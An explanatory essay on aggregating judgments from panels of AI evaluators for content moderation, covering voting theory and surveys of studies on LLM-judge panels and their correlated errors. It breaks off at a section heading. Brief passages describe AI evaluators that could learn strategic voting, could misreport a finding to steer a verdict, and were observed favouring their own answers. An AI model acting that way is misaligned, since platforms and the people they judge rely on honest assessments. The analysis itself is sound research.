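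The platform could also rewrite the rule so that both conditions are necessary for a violation but not sufficient. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proved that majority voting avoids contradiction exactly when the logic can be written as a list of requirements that each link at most two propositions. "No violation without P" and "no violation without Q" both qualify, but "P and Q together make a violation" links three propositions and causes the dilemma. Under the rewritten rule, the panel could consistently find that the dunce-cap comment met both conditions but was not a violation, though users would find bans harder to predict.

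A group can still combine its judgments despite impossibility results of this kind, as Slavkovik (2016) points out in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*. Many procedures are workable, but they can give different answers, so somebody has to choose among them.

### Voting on the conditions or on the verdict

Accuracy is one basis for choosing a method, if the epistemic view holds and each condition has a correct answer. Alabert and Farré (2018) compared the methods in a simple model in *The doctrinal paradox*. The model assumes that all evaluators are equally accurate on each condition, that they judge independently of one another, and that an evaluator's judgment of P does not affect its judgment of Q.

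Suppose there are three evaluators, each right 70% of the time on each condition, and the comment is a true violation. A majority is right about any one condition with probability 0.784, so premise-based voting finds the violation with probability 0.784² = 0.61. An evaluator voting on the verdict needs to be right about both conditions, which happens with probability 0.7² = 0.49. A majority of three such evaluators finds the violation with probability

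3 × 0.49² × 0.51 + 0.49³ = 0.49

or slightly less than one evaluator alone.

If the comment meets only one condition, premise-based voting wrongly bans it when the majority is right about that condition and wrong about the other. This happens with probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.17, so the panel clears 83% of these comments. Under conclusion-based voting, each evaluator wrongly finds a violation with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A majority makes this error 11% of the time, so the panel clears 89%.

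| Panel, 70% accuracy per condition | True violations found | Comments meeting one condition, correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 49% | 79% |
| Three, conclusion-based | 49% | 89% |
| Three, premise-based | 61% | 83% |
| Eleven, conclusion-based | 47% | 99% |
| Eleven, premise-based | 85% | 93% |

Adding evaluators to a conclusion-based panel makes it slightly worse at finding violations, because each evaluator identifies a violation only 49% of the time, and Condorcet's theorem works in reverse below one half. For a rule with two conditions, adding evaluators helps only if each is more than about 71% accurate per condition (the square root of one half). This threshold rises to 79% for three conditions and 87% for five. A platform whose rules have many conditions therefore needs very accurate evaluators before it can safely let them vote on the verdict alone.

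Premise-based voting identifies more violations but also bans more permitted comments, so the choice depends on which error is worse. Alabert and Farré found that for three evaluators with 70% accuracy, premise-based voting is better unless wrongful bans are weighted more than 0.7/0.3 (about 2.3) times as heavily as missed violations. A platform that considers a wrongful ban three times as bad as a missed violation should let its panel vote directly on the verdict.

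Those weights apply to error rates, however, so the comparison changes when violations are rare. If comments that meet exactly one condition outnumber true violations by nine to one, there are nine times as many chances to ban a comment wrongly as to miss a violation. Premise-based voting is then better only if a miss is at least about four times as harmful as a wrongful ban. When any one of several conditions is enough for a violation, as in a ban on posts containing either threats or slurs, the difference between the methods reverses, and premise-based voting finds fewer violations than conclusion-based voting but also wrongly bans fewer permitted posts.

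A platform that explains its decisions has another reason to take votes on each condition. In the model, one evaluator clears 79% of the comments that meet only one of the two conditions, but it judges both conditions correctly on only 49%. On the other 30%, it reaches the right verdict with at least one wrong finding, and an explanation based on that finding would mislead a writer trying to learn what the rule allows.

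The model probably makes premise-based voting look better than it is, because it assumes that an evaluator judges the two conditions independently. A language model that has just decided a comment is cruel may be more likely to decide that it also has a target. Asking about each condition in a separate prompt might reduce this dependence. If all the evaluators always make the same mistakes, both voting methods are exactly as accurate as one evaluator.

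In the model, the two methods disagree on 13% of true violations and on 6% of comments that meet one condition. A larger panel doesn't necessarily make the methods less likely to disagree. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) proves that, for any number of conditions and any fixed voting thresholds, the worst-case chance of disagreement between the methods either shrinks towards zero as the group grows or stays substantial. On true violations, this chance shrinks towards zero when accuracy is just above 71%, but below that mark the methods nearly always disagree if the panel is very large.

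### How many votes a ban should need

Any vote the panel takes also needs a threshold. A majority is the usual choice, but a platform can require a supermajority or unanimity to ban. A higher threshold reduces wrongful bans but increases missed violations. The table shows a panel of nine independent evaluators deciding a single question, each right 70% of the time on both violations and permitted comments.

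| Votes needed to ban | Violations found | Permitted comments wrongly banned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | nearly 100% | 96% |
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 2.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% |
| 9 of 9 | 4% | 0.002% |

The best threshold depends on how common violations are and how bad each kind of error is. Each vote to ban multiplies the odds of a violation by 7/3, and each vote to keep divides them by 7/3. If one comment in ten breaks the rule, the chance that a given comment does is 21% after a 5–4 vote to ban, 59% after 6–3 and 88% after 7–2. A platform that considers the two errors equally bad should therefore require six votes to ban, and one that considers a wrongful ban five times as bad as a missed violation should require seven.

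High thresholds offer a much worse trade-off when evaluators share errors. In the earlier example, where a common draw fixes all nine votes in 40% of cases, majority voting finds 82% of violations and wrongly bans 18% of permitted comments. Requiring unanimity cuts the violations found to 30% but still bans 12% of permitted comments, because a shared error can make all nine evaluators vote for a ban.

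### Strategic voting

These figures assume that every evaluator votes according to its own judgment. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that this is often not the best strategy for human voters, even when they all want the correct outcome. A vote matters only when it changes the result, so a rational voter should consider how the others must have voted for that to happen, and what those votes imply about the correct outcome.

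Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this reasoning to juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). If conviction requires unanimity, a juror's vote matters only when all the others vote to convict. A juror with private doubts may decide that eleven other people are unlikely to be wrong and vote to convict. But if every juror reasons like this, a unanimous verdict no longer means that all twelve were convinced.

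The effect can be large. In this example, the nine voters from the table judge comments that are equally likely to be violations or permitted, and both errors are equally bad. In the equilibrium that Feddersen and Pesendorfer studied, where no voter can improve the result by changing strategy alone, a voter who thinks the comment is permitted still votes to ban it 77% of the time. Under unanimity, the panel then finds 52% of violations and bans 20% of permitted comments. Under majority rule, where these voters have no reason to misreport, it finds 90% of violations and bans 10% of permitted comments. Unanimity therefore protects the innocent less well than majority rule here, although protecting them is the usual argument for it.

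AI evaluators have little reason to vote strategically in the simplest kind of panel. A model can't work out when its vote would matter unless it knows that it is on a panel and what the threshold is, and a platform can withhold both facts. A model trained to match reference labels also gains nothing in training from the panel's success. This would change if developers rewarded evaluators for the panel's verdict. Training would then reinforce whatever voting habits improved the group's result, and a model could learn to vote strategically without reasoning about strategy.

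Premise-based voting also lets an evaluator change the verdict by misreporting a finding. Evaluator B judges that the dunce-cap comment should stay up, but its honest vote for P helps to get the comment banned. If B falsely denied P, P would get only one of three votes and the comment would stay up. A model that prioritized verdicts over findings would have an incentive to do this.

Evaluators may also favour their own work. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had six OpenAI and Anthropic models from the GPT-4o and Claude 3 generations answer the same questions and then rank all six anonymised answers, including their own. On a set of general questions, every model ranked itself higher than its peers did. Claude 3 Opus gave itself an average rank of 3.2, where 1 is best, while its peers gave it 4.1. On mathematics, two models ranked themselves lower than their peers did.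 The favouritism looks more like bias than strategy, since a strategic voter would adjust to how it expected the others to vote, but the study didn't test for strategic voting.

### Choosing among three or more options

If the platform can attach a warning label as well as ban or keep a comment, the evaluators may rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
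| Evaluator A | ban | label | keep |
| Evaluator B | label | keep | ban |
| Evaluator C | keep | ban | label |

Two of the panel's three members prefer banning to labelling, two prefer labelling to keeping, and two prefer keeping to banning. Whatever the panel chooses, a majority would prefer something else. If the panel votes on the options in pairs, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. This pattern is called a majority cycle, and Condorcet also discovered it. According to Grandi, it has the same logical source as the discursive dilemma, because the requirement that a ranking be consistent links three propositions: if ban beats label and label beats keep, then ban beats keep.

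Cycles may be uncommon for penalties that run from mild to severe. If every evaluator has a top choice on that scale and ranks options lower the further they are from it, majority voting produces no cycle. Evaluator C does not meet this condition because it ranks both extremes above the middle, perhaps on the grounds that a label only draws attention to an insult.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that better voting rules can't remove the problem altogether. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest requirements:

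- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single voter always determines the outcome.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Most practical voting rules give up the last requirement, so adding a third option can change which of the first two wins. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover scores, so a panel could avoid it by having each evaluator rate every option from 0 to 100. The platform would then have to assume that a 70 from one model means the same as a 70 from another.

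### Copies of options and copies of evaluators

Adding a third option can distort a vote if it nearly duplicates one of the first two. Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones. Suppose three of five evaluators prefer keeping a comment to banning it, and the other two prefer banning it. The platform uses the Borda count, in which each evaluator gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Keeping wins by three points to two. The platform then adds "ban with a day's notice", which every evaluator ranks just below an ordinary ban. The three who prefer keeping now give it two points each, for a total of six. The ordinary ban gets one point from each of them and two from each of the others, so it wins with seven, although no evaluator has changed their mind about keeping or banning.

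The same thing can happen when developers train a model on evaluators' choices between pairs of answers. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that an evaluator prefers answer i to answer j at 1/(1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data this method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would, by how often evaluators prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. Adding many paraphrases of one answer can therefore change the scores of all the others. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that are close to many others, though someone must first decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

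Public rankings of AI models also often use the Bradley–Terry method, so a company can shift its rivals' positions by entering several versions of one model. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to seek a different method.

Voting rules that resist cloned options don't protect against copies of an evaluator. If a panel votes 3–2 to keep a comment and the platform adds two copies of a model that voted to ban it, the result becomes 4–3 to ban. Any rule that gives every ballot equal weight has this weakness, which is another reason to give similar evaluators less weight.

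### Maximal lotteries and Kemeny ranking

Khalaf and colleagues build on maximal lotteries, a method from the 1960s that chooses by a weighted random draw. For each pair of options, Mᵢⱼ is the share of voters who prefer i to j minus the share who prefer j to i. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p such that, for every other set of probabilities q,

Σ pᵢ qⱼ Mᵢⱼ ≥ 0

No other option or mixture of options beats the lottery on average. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. In the cycle above, it gives each option a probability of one third. Adding an exact copy of an option only splits that option's probability between the copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still shift the result, however close they are.

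Small changes in who votes can also sharply change the result of a maximal lottery. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' examples, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which model 3 beats model 1. The lottery always picks model 1 if slightly more than half the voters are English speakers, but divides almost all the probability equally between models 1 and 3 if slightly fewer than half are.

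The researchers therefore proposed robust lotteries, which maximise the result for the worst-served group. They tested these on votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, and grouped the voters by language. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its weight on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread its weight over four models. Its win rate was clearly better in its worst language group and modestly lower in the groups where it did best. The voters were people, so the test doesn't show how the method would handle the shared errors of AI evaluators.

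A lottery is a reasonable way to divide users' requests among several good models, but it is hard to defend for norm decisions. Two writers who posted the same joke could get different penalties by chance, which violates the principle of treating like cases alike. The platform could instead give a human moderator a shortlist of the options that have a positive probability in the lottery.

Kemeny ranking avoids randomness, except in ties. It counts how many of the evaluators' pairwise preferences conflict with each possible ranking and chooses the ranking with the fewest conflicts. In the three-way cycle, each evaluator's own ranking has four conflicts and the other three rankings have five each, so the evaluators' rankings tie. When the majorities in a cycle are uneven, the method usually overrides the weakest one. Peyton Young showed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988) that if a true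 ranking exists, and each voter independently gets each pair right with the same probability above one half, the Kemeny ranking is the one most likely to be true.

Gao and colleagues tested Kemeny ranking and several other rules on the rankings their six models produced, using LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, as the reference standard. On the general questions, the Kemeny ranking had an average correlation of 0.37 with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best single model reached 0.31 and a Borda count reached 0.30, so combining the models' rankings did not always beat the best model. Kemeny ranking also limited the effect of self-preference. Including the models' rankings of their own answers moved most models by less than a tenth of a place, and the largest shift was about a third of a place.

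The lead over the best single model is small compared with the variation between questions, which had a standard deviation of about 0.5. The reference standard is also imprecise, because Chatbot Arena ranks models overall, and a low-ranked model may still have written the best answer to a particular question. The panel of six evaluators was less varied than its size suggests, since three were versions of GPT-4o and three were Claude models.

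## Experiments in which evaluators vote without talking

The simplest panel puts the same question to several models separately and counts their answers. Experiments with such panels can measure how often evaluators are wrong on the same cases, which the jury theorems have to assume. Few of these experiments involve norm decisions. Most use questions with an agreed answer, such as whether one sentence follows from another, because researchers can easily score thousands of them.

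### Three small models against GPT-4

Much of the interest in AI panels began with *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). At the time, developers usually used OpenAI's GPT-4 as their evaluator. The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, replaced it with PoLL, a panel of three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model independently judged whether another system's answer to a factual question contained the reference answer, and the panel adopted the majority verdict. The table shows how well each evaluator agreed with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, on three sets of questions.

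| Evaluator | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoLL | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |

PoLL did better than GPT-4 on all three sets and cost a seventh to an eighth as much to run. It beat its best single member on two of them, but only by 0.014 and 0.004, and it did worse than Haiku on the third.

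GPT-4 did worse as an evaluator than its reputation suggested, and some of PoLL's lead over it came from the prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using outside knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. When they told it not to "overthink", its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, about level with GPT-3.5.

The panel had a clearer advantage in treating different systems evenly. On one set of questions, every evaluator that was also being tested marked its own answers more generously than any other evaluator did. On another set, the gap between GPT-3.5's marks and the annotators' had a standard deviation across systems of 6.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for PoLL. A panel of unrelated models dilutes this favouritism because at most one member is marking its own answer, but it can't dilute a bias that all three members share.

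### Nine models and about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much evaluators' mistakes overlap. The panel had nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models read a pair of sentences and said whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In a third dataset, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and their most common answer was the reference standard. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among items on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot. A fourth test used RewardBench, where the evaluator picks the better of two chatbot answers.

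| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel | Best single member | Prediction for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI the nine models averaged 67.5%, so voting was clearly better than picking one at random. But the panel beat its best member, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, by two items in 1,000, and tied votes alone affected 11 items. On the other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

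Extra evaluators added little. Five models provided almost 2.0 effective votes on MNLI, and adding the other four raised that to 2.2. Dropping Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro increased the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and six of the nine possible removals helped at least slightly. Kohli estimated that ten randomly drawn human labels provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three inference datasets.

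#### What the independent prediction means

To predict how accurate independent evaluators would have been, Kohli counted how often each model gave each label when the correct label was, for example, "contradiction". Kohli did this separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, then simulated 10,000 rounds of voting per item. Each round drew every model's vote from those frequencies, independently of the other eight, and took the majority. The predicted accuracy on MNLI was 94%, 22 points above the real panel's.

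The simulation treats all items in a difficulty group alike, but some items mislead nearly every model and others almost none. The 22-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much the nine models could have gained from a better procedure. Using ten difficulty groups instead of three doubled the share of the gap that difficulty explained, but only to 13.5%. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's terms, most of the gap comes from features of particular problems that human disagreement doesn't capture.

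The reference answers are also debatable for some of these items. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Of the 51, 36 came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the human raters had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer, so some of these shared errors may be defensible minority readings. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, though, because the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

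Because the models tended to make the same errors, their agreement was much weaker evidence that a label was correct. When all nine gave the same label, they were right 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right 99.98% of the time.

Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output barely affected the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Pairs of models from different companies were only slightly less correlated than the two same-company pairs, averaging 0.39 against about 0.44. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

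#### Why weighting closed so little of the gap

Kohli then tried to improve on simple majority voting. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates every evaluator's error pattern and the correct labels together, from the votes alone. Another weights each vote by the evaluator's accuracy on separate, labelled items. The best result came from Dawid–Skene on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% and closed 11% of the gap to the independent prediction. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene did worse than simple majority voting, probably because it treats shared errors as evidence for the wrong label.

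Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the evaluators, not in how their votes are combined. That must be right for the items that all nine got wrong, since no weighting can produce an answer that none of them gave. But the test of accuracy-weighted voting was weak because individual accuracies on MNLI were similar, ranging from 64% to 72%. With these accuracies as weights, the four best evaluators have a combined weight of 2.78 and the other five have 3.30, so weighting could change the result only when the ordinary vote was tied. Log-odds weights, the theoretically recommended choice, would have changed almost no additional results.

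Following one evaluator and ignoring the rest, which is also a form of weighting, would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Better procedures were therefore possible on those datasets if someone could tell which evaluator to follow.

Picking the best member in advance isn't always easy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best member on both SNLI and RewardBench, but a team that chose it on that basis would have scored 68.3% on MNLI, well below the panel's 72.0%. A team with a few hundred labelled items of the kind it faced would often have chosen well, though, and a lead of 6.5 points on SNLI is too large to be luck. Voting is most useful to a team without such labels, as protection against choosing the wrong member.

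None of these tasks involves judging whether someone broke a rule. The sentence pairs come without a policy, a thread or a writer whose intent matters, so 0.39 may not hold for content moderation. He and colleagues found that models often split over vague rules. Their errors may overlap less on such rules, but the models may also all be less accurate. Even if they disagree often, their errors could still be strongly correlated on the cases that most of them get wrong.

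### How widely models share their mistakes

Errors also overlap among models other than these nine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350. Kohli cites its finding that, on some benchmarks, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. If errors were random, two models that both missed a four-option question would match only a third of the time. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), both that study and *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, which bears on whether better models will make better panels. One plausible reason is that progress removes careless, idiosyncratic mistakes first. The remaining mistakes would include those caused by misleading questions, faulty answer keys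 and misconceptions common in the training text.

#### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Legal questions are somewhat closer to norm decisions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and a documented legal basis. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

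The vote still outscored 11 of the 15 models and beat their average by about ten points. Some of the shortfall against the best model came from including weak models, the worst of which scored 57.7%. Unequal skill can't explain the whole shortfall, because 15 independent voters with the same 74.6% average accuracy would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

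At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, and every model missed the other five. In two of these, the correct option was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid in favour of something concrete. A third required a government resolution that the prompt didn't include. The researchers classed a fourth as ambiguous, and the fifth depended on a contested doctrine about when criminal law begins to protect life. At least three of the five reflect a problem with the question or an unresolved legal dispute as much as a gap in the models' knowledge. Disputed norm decisions are likely to have these problems more often.

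The questions also tested knowledge of the law more than its application to messy facts. A model can accurately describe what a statute forbids and still misjudge whether a particular joke violates it.

#### Questions that every model gets wrong

When every member of a panel is wrong, any procedure that selects one of their answers is wrong too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, used this to set a ceiling on the accuracy of such procedures. If β is the share of questions that every model misses, a vote can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was 5.2% and the ceiling was 94.8%. With only 17 such problems, the true β could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%.

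Error correlation doesn't determine β. Suppose three evaluators are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. In one such panel, either none or two of the members are wrong on each case, and the four possible combinations are equally likely. All three are never wrong together, yet the majority is right only a quarter of the time. In another, either one or all three members are wrong, and the four possible combinations are again equally likely. All three are wrong together a quarter of the time, and the majority is right the other three quarters.

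Chen found that a standard statistical model fitted to the measured correlations predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on 2.1% of the problems, less than half the observed rate. The underestimate grew with the number of AI models. A developer who wants to know how often a panel fails together therefore has to count joint failures directly.

The question format also changes β a great deal. Chen could check 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, and at least one model answered each of them correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for free-text answers, every model failed on 10 of them. Some models presumably find the right option by luck or elimination when they can see it.

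A choice between banning and keeping a comment has only two options, so at least one member of a large panel will nearly always be right, and the ceiling will be close to 100%. That ceiling is of little use to a platform, because a majority vote fails whenever most members are wrong. Chen's results for actual votes are more useful. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, the majority did worse than the trio's best member by an average of 2 points on an easy mix of questions and 10 points on a hard set.

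Chen also compared panels of different models, roughly similar in skill, with repeated runs of one model. Three votes from different models beat three runs of the best model by 2.7 points on average. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between runs of the same one. On mathematics the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Variety seems to help when the members are about equally good, but the benefit is small enough for one weak member to cancel it.

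#### Error rates matter as much as variety

The same trade-off appears when two evaluators check the same claim. If their chances of accepting a false claim are p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose each of two evaluators accepts 20% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of false claims, and at 0.26, they both accept 8.2%. But if the lower correlation requires using models that each accept 23% of false claims, the overlap rises to 9.9%.

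Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open-weight models from five families. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, rather than the models' stated verdicts. Pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the models, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Probes made fewer shared mistakes than the verdicts did (9.1% against 13.3%), but only because they were more accurate, since their errors were just as correlated.

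The researchers also devised a way to check for shared errors without labels. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. A platform could try this by asking in separate prompts whether the comment about Dana breaks the rule and whether the rule allows it. The check can't detect a mistake that both evaluators make consistently, and training models to avoid contradicting themselves would make it less informative.

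### When agreement is good evidence

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports a more encouraging result than these. Liu had one model write 12 solutions to each problem, then compared methods for picking the best one. In the panel method, four models from different companies each solved the problem once, without seeing the 12 solutions or each other's work. Liu then selected the solution whose final answer most of the four had reached.

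On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the panel picked a correct solution 96.6% of the time. The best of four verifiers, models specially trained to grade solutions, did so 95.6% of the time. That difference could be due to chance, but the panel's lead over the other three verifiers was statistically significant. On graduate-level science, the panel scored 35.9% and the best verifier 32.3%, again within the margin of error. A single model that read the solutions and marked them out of ten scored 26.3%.

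Liu's models did not make more independent mistakes than Kohli's. Their average error correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.39 on MNLI. The likelier explanation is the form of the answer. A mathematics problem has one right answer and countless wrong ones, so two models that fail usually disagree with each other, and two that agree are usually right. Liu expresses the chance that all M models give the same wrong answer as

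sᴹ × E[(1 − p)ᴹ]

where p is the chance that a model solves a given problem, E averages over problems of varying difficulty, and s is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular error. Take four models with 70% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.4. Under Liu's assumptions about how difficulty varies, all four are wrong on 9.3% of problems. If half of the wrong answers fall on the popular error, they agree on it in only 0.6% of cases.

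When the only options are to ban or keep a comment, there is one wrong answer, so s equals 1 and all four models agree on the wrong verdict in the full 9.3% of cases. In Liu's results, unanimous errors were also more common when there were fewer possible answers. The four models were unanimously wrong on 0.4% of the 500 mathematics problems and on 14.3% of a set of ten-option questions.

Shared conventions can also produce unanimous errors on open-ended questions. In one chemistry problem, all four models gave an energy per mole, the usual textbook unit, but the answer key gave it per gram. Evaluators could similarly all read a platform's rule in the conventional way when its moderators had settled on a different reading.

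A platform might get some of the benefit by asking each evaluator which clause a comment breaks and why, instead of asking only for a verdict. Evaluators that make mistakes would then have more ways to differ from each other. Narrower questions are also harder to answer correctly, so the gain isn't assured.

The choice of baseline explains some of the remaining difference from Kohli. Liu compared the panel with trained verifiers and with repeated runs of one model. Liu concedes that the vote does not beat the strongest member when members differ greatly in strength, but argues that developers rarely know in advance which member is strongest.

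### Requiring every evaluator to approve

Majority voting treats both kinds of error alike. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested a stricter rule on AI-written database queries, accepting a query only if every evaluator called it correct. They wrote 82 requests about an online shop's database, and the six models that did best at turning requests into queries then judged the resulting 492 queries. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten different copies of the database.

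The researchers tried every possible panel of one to six models. Some single evaluators accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three also accepted nearly all the correct queries, and they accepted just below about 60% of the wrong ones. If three evaluators each accepted 60% of wrong queries independently, a panel that required all three to agree would accept only 22%. The small improvement suggests that the strongest evaluators wrongly accepted many of the same queries. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected many more correct ones.

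Results depended on which models were on the panel as well as how many. Panels with the two strongest evaluators often ranked near the top among panels of their size, and those with weaker ones often ranked near the bottom. The estimates for wrong queries are probably imprecise, because five of the six models wrote correct queries for almost every request, leaving few mistakes to catch. Ullah and Serwadda didn't test majority voting, so their results can't show that unanimity is the better rule.

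In moderation, the equivalent rule would leave a comment up only if every evaluator cleared it, so one vote against it would take it down. That may suit threats of violence, where a miss can do serious harm and a human can restore a wrongly removed post. If the rule were applied to mockery of a town treasurer, it would remove much permitted speech.

### Learning whom to trust

Kohli also tried giving less weight to evaluators whose votes closely match the others', using a method from investment theory, where a fund holds less of shares that rise and fall together. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, closing 21% of the gap to the independent prediction, but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli left the method out of the "at most 11%" figure because it was so unstable. With nine evaluators there are 36 correlations to estimate, and small errors in them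 can produce extreme weights.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the hidden influences that evaluators share, such as a bias toward longer answers, in an attempt to separate them from real quality. Kohli reports that an earlier version reduced aggregation error by up to 25%. Whether this would help with norm decisions depends on what the evaluators share. The method may be able to correct for a bias toward length, but if every model misreads "humiliate" in the same way, no one could detect the error from the votes alone.

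Another possibility is to learn which model to believe on each question. Chen tested four systems that used the question to predict which model would answer it best. None did reliably better than always using the best single model. One was a language model given a summary of every candidate's strengths, and it chose the same top model every time. The text of a question seems to contain little information about which model will get it right when good models disagree.

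In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a system that also uses the answers themselves, drawn from three small models' responses to questions in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. It used the similarity of the answers, how sound the reasoning looked, and each model's stated confidence and past performance. The system was 4.6 points more accurate than the best of the three models and 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin, with only 200 test questions per subject. Kallem also reports drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that has only 817, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

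*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) applied learned weights to forecasting. Fifteen models estimated the probability of events such as the Doomsday Clock moving to within a minute of midnight. Douven trained the weights on 160 earlier questions and tested them on 94 that were settled after all the models' training data ended. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The learned weights scored 0.241, better than a simple average (0.313) and every individual model.

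Models whose errors were less like the others' tended to get larger weights, and the weights had almost no relation to individual accuracy. With only 15 models, this pattern could be chance, but it fits the theory that adding a model with independent errors helps more than adding a good but redundant one. Nine models received negative weights, so a high estimate from any of them lowered the combined forecast.

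The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, however, because answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. The models were often confidently wrong, so pulling their forecasts towards 50% improves the score even with little information about the events. Douven found a formula that did nearly as well, at 0.243, using only the difference between two models' estimates. Its output always stays between 27% and 73%. Such hedging doesn't help a platform that has to either ban a comment or keep it. On right-or-wrong accuracy, the learned weights scored 57% and the average of the models 51%.

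Apart from Dawid–Skene, the methods tested here for weighting models or choosing among them were trained on cases with known answers. A platform could use the same cases to find its best single evaluator, so a learned rule has to beat that evaluator to justify the cost of running the whole panel. Kallem's rule did, and so did Douven's by the Brier score, but Kohli's correlation-based weights fell short on three of four datasets. For norm decisions, the known answers may also go out of date. If the platform rewrites its rule on humiliation, or a company updates one of the models, the old cases are no longer a reliable guide to which evaluator to trust.

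## Experiments in which evaluators deliberate on questions with known answers

An evaluator that notices something the others missed gets only one vote, but deliberation gives it a chance to persuade them. Like the voting experiments, most experiments on deliberation use questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems and medical exams, so their results may not carry over to disputed rules.

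### What discussion does to groups of people

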